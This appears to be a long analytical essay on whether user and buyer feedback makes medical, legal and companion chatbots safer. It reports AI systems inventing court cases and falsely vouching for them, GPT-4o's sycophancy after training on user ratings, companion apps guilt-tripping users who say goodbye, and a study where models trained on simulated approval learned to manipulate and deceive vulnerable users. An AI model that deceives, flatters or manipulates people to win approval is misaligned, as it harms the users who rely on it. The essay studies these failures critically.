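AI has become very good at diagnostic puzzles. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which tests to order. Park (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that it diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians diagnosed 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

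Specialists would normally handle cases this hard, so the physicians were at some disadvantage. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it didn't measure what happens to patients. But the large gap is strong evidence that AI can diagnose difficult cases.

Every case came with a known diagnosis, so Microsoft could score each attempt without any patient noticing an error. The result is therefore not evidence that customers made the system better. Benchmarks like this can guide developers long before patient outcomes do. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported scores of up to 85 per cent on such cases in June 2025. Microsoft is only now turning to real patients, in a study with a Boston hospital.

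Benchmarks also test models without their users. In the Oxford trial, models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about a topic while people using them got fewer than 20 per cent of the matching scenarios right. Simulating the participants with language models also overstated performance, as the simulated participants named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did.

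Clinicians can catch some of what benchmarks miss. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* credits clinicians and external reviewers for work on the company's health products. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that Google had physicians watch every one of those conversations. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

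The commercial argument may be stronger when the buyer is a hospital. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system employs people who can judge it, sees many patients and can compare results. Hospitals could therefore discipline vendors in a way that individual patients can't, and the public would benefit if vendors used the same improved models in their consumer products. But vendors might give consumers a weaker model because it costs less to run and few consumers would notice the difference.

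Fear of lawsuits may also make vendors more careful, which could explain why ChatGPT Health sent so many healthy people to the doctor. But such caution wasn't evident in the Oxford trial, where people who used the models didn't rate their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did.

Real conversations can partly show whether ordinary users have made the advice safer. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of each answer. In each country, between 21 and 26 per cent of the health conversations contained an answer it rated high-risk.

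The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. ChatGPT was attracting hundreds of millions of users during these years. If their reactions had been pushing OpenAI towards safer medical advice, one would expect the share to have fallen. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less and answer more, which users generally like. If so, this would be another case where a company loses customers by being careful.

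This evidence has several weaknesses. An AI model judged the risk, and nobody checked whether the users came to harm. The participants were crowdworkers and not typical of their countries, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of a new model from the effect of when people used it. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-5.2.

The study also found faults that users would have struggled to notice. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that in 56 of them ChatGPT had failed to refer the user to a professional or had played down the urgency. When Gemini re-rated answers using a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were rated high-risk. The change was largest for fitness advice. A workout plan that is fine for most people may be dangerous for someone who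 told the chatbot a month ago that they had just had surgery, and that person may not realise that a warning is missing.

### Therapy chatbots

People who use a chatbot for therapy have to judge it while distressed, and they may prefer replies that agree with them to replies that help. In the same data, between 23 and 34 per cent of conversations about emotional wellbeing were high-risk. Some answers validated harmful behaviour or encouraged users to rely on ChatGPT during a crisis. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute these answers mainly to sycophancy. People who use a chatbot this way are also less likely to get a second opinion. JUCM's *One-Third of Adults Use AI For Health, Avoiding Professional Care* reports that 58 per cent of those who sought mental health advice from AI had no professional follow-up.

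The test of ChatGPT Health included seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts. The product is supposed to show an alert that directs such people to crisis support, but the alert appeared in only 41 of 224 replies. For one patient, who had already identified a method, the alert appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms, and never when it also contained laboratory results and vital signs. Someone who didn't get the alert would have had no way of knowing that it should have appeared.

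A controlled trial can measure a chatbot's effect on health, which is something individual users can't do. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent in the Therabot group, clearly more than in the group that waited. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the result is a poor guide to how an unsupervised chatbot would perform. But the trial does show that AI therapy can help and that a developer can demonstrate the benefit.

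Woebot, an older therapy chatbot, closed in June 2025 despite having published trials. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Meanwhile, general chatbots that don't claim to treat anything could answer the same people's questions without that authorisation.

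Woebot's replies came largely from scripts, and many users may have found newer chatbots better to talk to, so we can't conclude that customers compared Woebot with ChatGPT and chose the less tested product. But a company that spends years on trials and regulatory approval needs to charge the kind of price premium Klein and Leffler described, and its customers can't easily see what they would be paying for.

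The ratings below apply to products that members of the public use on their own. Emotional attachment can keep people using a harmful product, but this matters more for companion apps.

| Condition | Advice about symptoms | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Weak: most people recover whatever the chatbot told them | Weak: moods change for many reasons |
| Attributability | Partial: the transcript survives, but the illness and the patient's choices also matter | Weak: life events could explain most outcomes |
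| Repeat use | Strong: people return and can switch easily, though often with a different complaint | Partial: switching means telling the whole story again |
| Bounded damage | Weak: a missed emergency can kill | Weak: a mishandled crisis can kill |
| Competent evaluators | Weak: laypeople struggle to spot inaccurate answers | Weak: users may prefer harmful agreement |

### Who catches what patients miss?

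Regulators review drugs and many devices before sale and then collect reports of harm, so medicine doesn't normally rely on patients to discover which treatments are unsafe. Regulators have done less about chatbots. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA loosened its guidance on some AI health software on 6 January 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health launched, and didn't directly address consumer chatbots. OpenAI at first left the EU, Switzerland and the UK out of the launch, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. Stricter rules there are one possible reason.

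Some US states have restricted AI therapy. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to 10,000 dollars per violation. Such a law is easier to enforce against an app that advertises therapy than against a general chatbot that people use for it. It could therefore push users from specialised products, which may have been tested, towards general ones. Requiring evidence of safety for any chatbot that regularly gives mental health advice would avoid this problem, but such a rule would be harder to write.

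Independent testers can move faster than regulators. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls its ChatGPT Health study the first independent safety evaluation of the product, and it appeared less than seven weeks after the launch. The researchers published all 960 prompts and answers, so others could challenge the conclusions, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues soon did. But such a test covers one version of a product, and OpenAI can change the model soon afterward.

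Roy Chowdhury and Garimella propose a system similar to drug safety monitoring, in which researchers keep examining conversations that users have agreed to share. This could reveal risky answers that neither the user nor the vendor had noticed. To learn which answers hurt people, researchers would also need to match the conversations with medical records, or doctors would need to ask patients what a chatbot had told them before the visit.

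## Do courts correct what legal chatbots get wrong?

When a lawyer relies on a court case that a chatbot invented, the other side can expose the mistake within days, whereas patients may never discover that a chatbot advised them badly.

In countries such as the US and Britain, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation shows where to find the decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints the decisions of US federal appeals courts. Anyone can look there to see whether the case exists. The judge may check, and the opposing lawyer has a good reason to, because showing that a cited case doesn't exist can win the argument. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes checking the other side's citations as both a professional obligation and a strategic necessity.

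Scientists also cite sources that anyone can look up, but a scientific paper has no opposing side looking for errors in it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that scientists had added 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Making citations public evidently does little to correct them unless someone gains by checking.

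### Mata v. Avianca

In the first famous case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He told it to argue his position and then to "show me more cases", and it responded with made-up cases.

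Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge's order on sanctions, sets out what happened next:

- On 1 March, Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document without reading any of the cases it cited.
- On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven.
- On 11 and 12 April, after searching for the cases itself, the court ordered LoDuca to produce nine of them.
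- On 25 April, he submitted copies or excerpts of eight. ChatGPT had written six of these.
- On 25 May, after the judge threatened sanctions, Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.
- On 22 June, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of 5,000 dollars.

The longest of the fake opinions, *Varghese*, starts as a wrongful death claim and turns into a complaint from a man who was denied a seat on an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it replied that it was and that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

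Judge Castel punished the lawyers largely for standing by the fake cases after Avianca had questioned whether the cases were real. He wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

### More than 2,300 cases

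Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting similar cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 206 in July (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026).

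Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Penalties are usually modest. Fewer than half of the entries for US lawyers record either a professional sanction or a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment is 3,000 dollars and the largest is about 110,000. Lawyers who hide the mistake tend to fare worse. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers 2,500 dollars each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal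 briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a judge fined a lawyer 1,000 dollars and sent him on a three-hour course but still granted part of his motion. People who represent themselves have no law licence at risk, but they can lose their case. In an early entry from Maine, the court dismissed a litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's costs.

The rise has three plausible causes: more people used AI, courts got better at spotting its mistakes, and sanctions failed to deter. Vaquill counted 4 entries for US lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, although Willison had expected the publicity around *Mata* to keep lawyers from making the same error. Sanctions and publicity clearly didn't deter everyone, but they may still have deterred many. If ten times as many lawyers used AI and each was half as likely to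 file an invented case, the count would still rise fivefold.

Use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Judges also now know what to look for, and people send Charlotin cases he might otherwise have missed. Nobody knows how many filings contain unchecked AI work, so his count can't be turned into an error rate.

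The quarterly case counts have started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this drop will disappear as Charlotin finds older cases. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, so at least 33 of those cases must date from before the fourth quarter. But the fall is probably real, and greater use of AI can't explain it. Charlotin mainly credits better models. Vladimir Gubailovsky, in the Russian outlet TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that supports this explanation. The newest models in the study almost never invented references.

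Invented references support the optimists' case, since users could check for them and vendors have largely fixed this notorious fault. Courts weren't the only source of pressure, because invented references also embarrassed scientists and students. The Stanford researchers found, however, that sycophancy had become worse over the same period. People in legal disputes usually hope to hear that they are right, so they are unlikely to complain when a chatbot agrees with them.

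### What a citation check misses

An electronic citation check can show that a case exists, but somebody has to read the decision to know whether it supports the argument. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass such a check.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis can misstate the cases they cite. Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting it under certain conditions. The defender would then read the case and find that it did not say this.

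*Mata* already contained this kind of error. Nearly all the real cases in the filing did not support the points Schwartz cited them for, and Avianca's lawyers noticed that too. But Castel imposed the sanctions for the invented cases, and he quoted an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements are not sanctionable" under the rule he was applying.

A lawyer can remove the signs of fabrication from a brief without fixing the error. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction deleted the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants caught this too, because they had read the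 decisions. A tenant facing a landlord's lawyer might not know how to check them. Such errors may be becoming more typical. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law.

Tools built for lawyers search real legal databases before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an early Stanford study in which commercial tools of this kind still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those products have since changed, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates. More recent court cases show only that the problem persists. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Vaquill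 found roughly 30 to 40 US entries that name a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can tell from these entries which product is the most reliable without knowing how often lawyers use each one.

Opponents also have no reason to correct mistakes that help them. If a chatbot drafts a tenant's defence to an eviction and overlooks the strongest argument, the landlord's lawyer may see the gap but won't mention it, and in many courts the judge will decide only the arguments that the parties present. The tenant loses and may conclude that the case was weak. Other errors keep people from going to court at all. If a chatbot gives someone a deadline that is too late, the error will come to light when the court rejects the filing, but someone who is wrongly told that the deadline has already passed may never file.

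### Advice that no court sees

Most legal questions, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit or whether a family qualifies for a benefit, never become lawsuits. If a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that the family doesn't qualify, the family doesn't apply and has no refusal to appeal. A defective will is an extreme case of a hidden error, since the defect may come to light only after the person who used the chatbot has died.

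*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) finds no empirical evidence on how often chatbots give the public legal advice or how good that advice is. Tests have mostly measured capabilities, such as performance on bar exams. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that such tests assume a lawyer will review the output. People without lawyers are more likely to describe their problem in ways that mislead a model, and less likely to notice when that happens.

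*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. The posters reported a favourable outcome in 50 per cent of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but 25.8 per cent where only the opponent had one. One possible reason is that lawyers notice when an authoritative-sounding letter gets the law wrong, whereas a landlord without a lawyer might pay the tenant who sent it. The tenant would then recommend the chatbot even though its advice was wrong. But opponents with lawyers may have had stronger cases, nobody verified the outcomes, and the data exclude people who used AI but didn't post about it.

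*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) bears on whether users can judge the advice themselves. It reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. A lawyer and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, each answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real online posts. In the first two experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

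| Group | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were somewhat more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. When they could see the source, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the third experiment, people told the two kinds of text apart more often than they would have by guessing. They were better at spotting AI than the participants who judged medical answers, but being able to tell who wrote an answer doesn't mean being able to tell whether it is right.

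Nobody graded the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people preferred worse advice. But in some pairs, ChatGPT and the lawyer gave conflicting advice. One person asked about a metal fence after the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right and no exception applied, someone who followed ChatGPT would have put up a fence they didn't want, with no reason to suspect a mistake.

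Another question named the wrong traffic law. ChatGPT explained the supposed offence as if the name were correct, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket was probably issued under. A current model would probably do better, but a layperson would still struggle to tell which answer had corrected the error.

The two uses of legal AI therefore earn very different ratings:

| Condition | Invented case in a court filing | Private advice on a lease, will or benefit |
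|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Strong: anyone can look up the citation | Weak: many people never learn that the advice was wrong |
| Attributability | Partial: the court identifies the error but often not the product | Partial: the chat survives, but few people will go back to it |
| Repeat use | Strong for lawyers, weaker for people with a single case | Partial: people return to the chatbot, but rarely with the same problem |
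| Bounded damage | Partial: most fines are small, but a client can lose the case | Partial: money can't always repair the loss of a home |
| Competent evaluators | Partial: judges and opponents are able, but don't choose the product | Weak: laypeople can't reliably judge the law |

### Who pays for the mistake?

Courts sanction the person who filed the document, and the opponent often pays to expose the error. The penalty affects the vendor only if the lawyer switches products or warns others. Other buyers would also need to know which product failed, but in Vaquill's analysis, 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers (79 per cent) list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Courts could strengthen buyer feedback with little extra work by requiring lawyers who file invented cases to name the tool they used.

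Much of the new checking comes from outsiders. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with court records. Westlaw and LexisNexis have added notices to court decisions that discuss fake citations, according to UNC Law Library. The notices stop later readers from mistaking an invented case for a real one, but they don't make the companies' AI tools more accurate.

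*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* notes that AI companies have changed how their chatbots respond to legal questions. OpenAI's terms also rule out legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. Such a term can help a vendor blame the user after something goes wrong. A warranty would do more for buyers. If a vendor promised to pay the fine whenever its tool invented a case, it would bear the cost of that error, and lawyers could compare vendors by what they promised.

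Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice can also try suing the vendor. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against Nippon and later wanted to reopen it. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she uploaded her correspondence with her lawyers to ChatGPT and asked whether they were gaslighting her. After it answered that they were, she fired them and, with ChatGPT's help, filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. The National Law Review reports at least 44 filings.

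Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports Nippon's claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, buyer feedback would have made matters worse, because the chatbot gave its user the answer she seemed to want while Nippon, which never chose the product, bore the consequences.

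Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying fault was design, not hallucination, because OpenAI built a system that didn't refuse to cross from giving legal information into practicing law. Nippon has asked for an injunction to stop ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice. An injunction would protect companies in Nippon's position, but it would also deprive people who can't afford a lawyer of the advice ChatGPT gets right.

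## Do users of companion apps reward the behaviour that is good for them?

A tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease wants the right answer, even if they can't tell whether an answer is right. People who talk to a chatbot for company may care more about feeling understood. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Chai offer conversations with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, and many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT for the same purpose.

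Vendors of companion apps get plenty of feedback. Users return often, notice a change of tone within minutes and can stop whenever they like. But they may keep talking because a chatbot flatters them or makes them feel guilty about leaving. A vendor that trains its model on whatever keeps users talking could therefore harm them while its usage figures improve.

### An update that did well with users

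OpenAI trains GPT-4o by scoring its answers with several reward signals. For an update in April 2025, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

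OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns. The company overruled them when tests showed that users kept coming back.

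All users had the ChatGPT update by Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Users on X and Reddit began baiting it into absurd compliments. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* recounts that one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

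The withdrawal supports the commercial argument, since public ridicule helped to remove a fault within days without court intervention. But users' ratings had also helped to cause the fault, and their behaviour in the test had persuaded OpenAI to release the faulty version. People who rate one pleasant answer at a time may miss a pattern that becomes obvious when thousands compare screenshots. The flattery was also unusually blatant. The restored version stayed on sale, although To Vima reports that it was still sycophantic.

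OpenAI had received a less obvious warning in March, when its leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe (The Star, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* points out that these messages sounded like praise. A vendor that looks for unhappy customers will overlook those who are delighted with a chatbot that feeds their delusions.

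OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery only if users tire of it rather than grow attached to it.

### Users who wanted the old model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts, with no notice period (Willison, 2025). Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. By 12 August, every paying user could select GPT-4o again.

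Not all the protesters wanted flattery, and they evidently had several reasons for wanting GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many writers objected mainly to losing the choice of model, and some found GPT-5 less creative. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection. Of the posts that fitted a theme, 15 per cent discussed experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People who post under a protest hashtag are, however, a poor sample of ChatGPT's users.

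The protest was very effective as buyer feedback, because customers got what they wanted in five days. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that the model it had brought back was harming some users. Some of these customers were punishing the company for being careful, so *r* in the earlier inequality, the chance that careful conduct would drive them away, was high.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. According to To Vima, people briefed on the decision said the company removed the model because it had found its potential for harm hard to contain. Lawyers for people suing OpenAI attributed the removal to the lawsuits. A California judge had just consolidated 13 cases involving users who had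 killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person.

The usage figure of 0.1 per cent is weak evidence that customers had rejected GPT-4o. Only people who paid at least 20 dollars a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, that share may have been hundreds of thousands of users, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. But most users had moved to newer models, which gives some support to the optimists, who would expect a vendor to find a warm personality that does less harm.

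*Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes a passage in which the *Times* reporter Kashmir Hill wrote that OpenAI had since made ChatGPT safer but that people used it less as a result.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Experiments can vary the flattery while keeping the rest of the product the same. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

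Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

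People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply.

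If people act on a preference for agreeable chatbots, market pressure will favour models that give them worse advice. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues often described the agreeable chatbot as fair or objective, so they didn't see themselves as choosing flattery. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot. People may have disliked being told they had behaved badly more than they liked being flattered. A tactful chatbot that described the other person's view might have scored as well as the flattering one. Participants also reported, after one conversation, only what they intended to do. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend may think less of the chatbot a year later. The results are good evidence about the ratings vendors collect straight after an answer, but weaker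 evidence about which product people keep using.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop users from ending a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps by having a language model play the user. In 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers counted the replies that used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic to prolong the conversation.

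| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave, but not that customers reward an app for doing so.

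The researchers then tested whether the tactics worked. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how much it would make them want to stop using such an app.

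| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| It hasn't had an answer yet | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

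In the table, people say they would leave an app that begs or threatens, so market feedback should push a vendor that values long-term customers to drop those tactics. But people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and the hint didn't make them any keener to quit the app. A vendor that tried all five tactics and kept the most profitable would choose this one. The hint worked by making people curious, and participants who received it did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more than others did.

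The harm from one such message is small, perhaps a minute and a half of the user's time. Most conversations also end without a goodbye. Users said goodbye in 12 per cent of real conversations with Flourish and 23 per cent of those with an older chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues mention that companion apps lose many of their users over time. This suggests that people don't find the apps hard to leave, although nobody has shown that they leave because of manipulation.

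### Are companions good for lonely people?

Many users have sound reasons to value a companion. De Freitas also led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), in which participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a comparison group. The comparison group's loneliness also fell over the week, possibly because people experienced the daily questionnaires as a form of care. Participants had expected less benefit than they got, so at least some users undervalue these products.

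Some people who loved GPT-4o understood what it was. The *Wall Street Journal* article that To Vima republished quotes a former family therapist who said her AI companion had made her more confident, and a marketer who said the model talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. The same model harmed others, but that is not enough reason to dismiss these accounts.

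*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial on this question, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice).

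On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, may explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start.

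The heaviest users were doing worst, yet a vendor that treats time spent as a sign of success would count them among its best customers. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and people may turn to a chatbot more often when they are already doing badly. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of existing companion-app users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

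Making a chatbot engaging was not clearly harmful in itself. People given the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 for those who typed. At equal amounts of use, they were less dependent on it than those who typed, though the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Most participants had never used a companion app, so the trial's results may not apply to people who consider a chatbot their partner.

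### Harm to a few users

Even if companions help most people, a vendor can miss serious harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate and deceive to win approval. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

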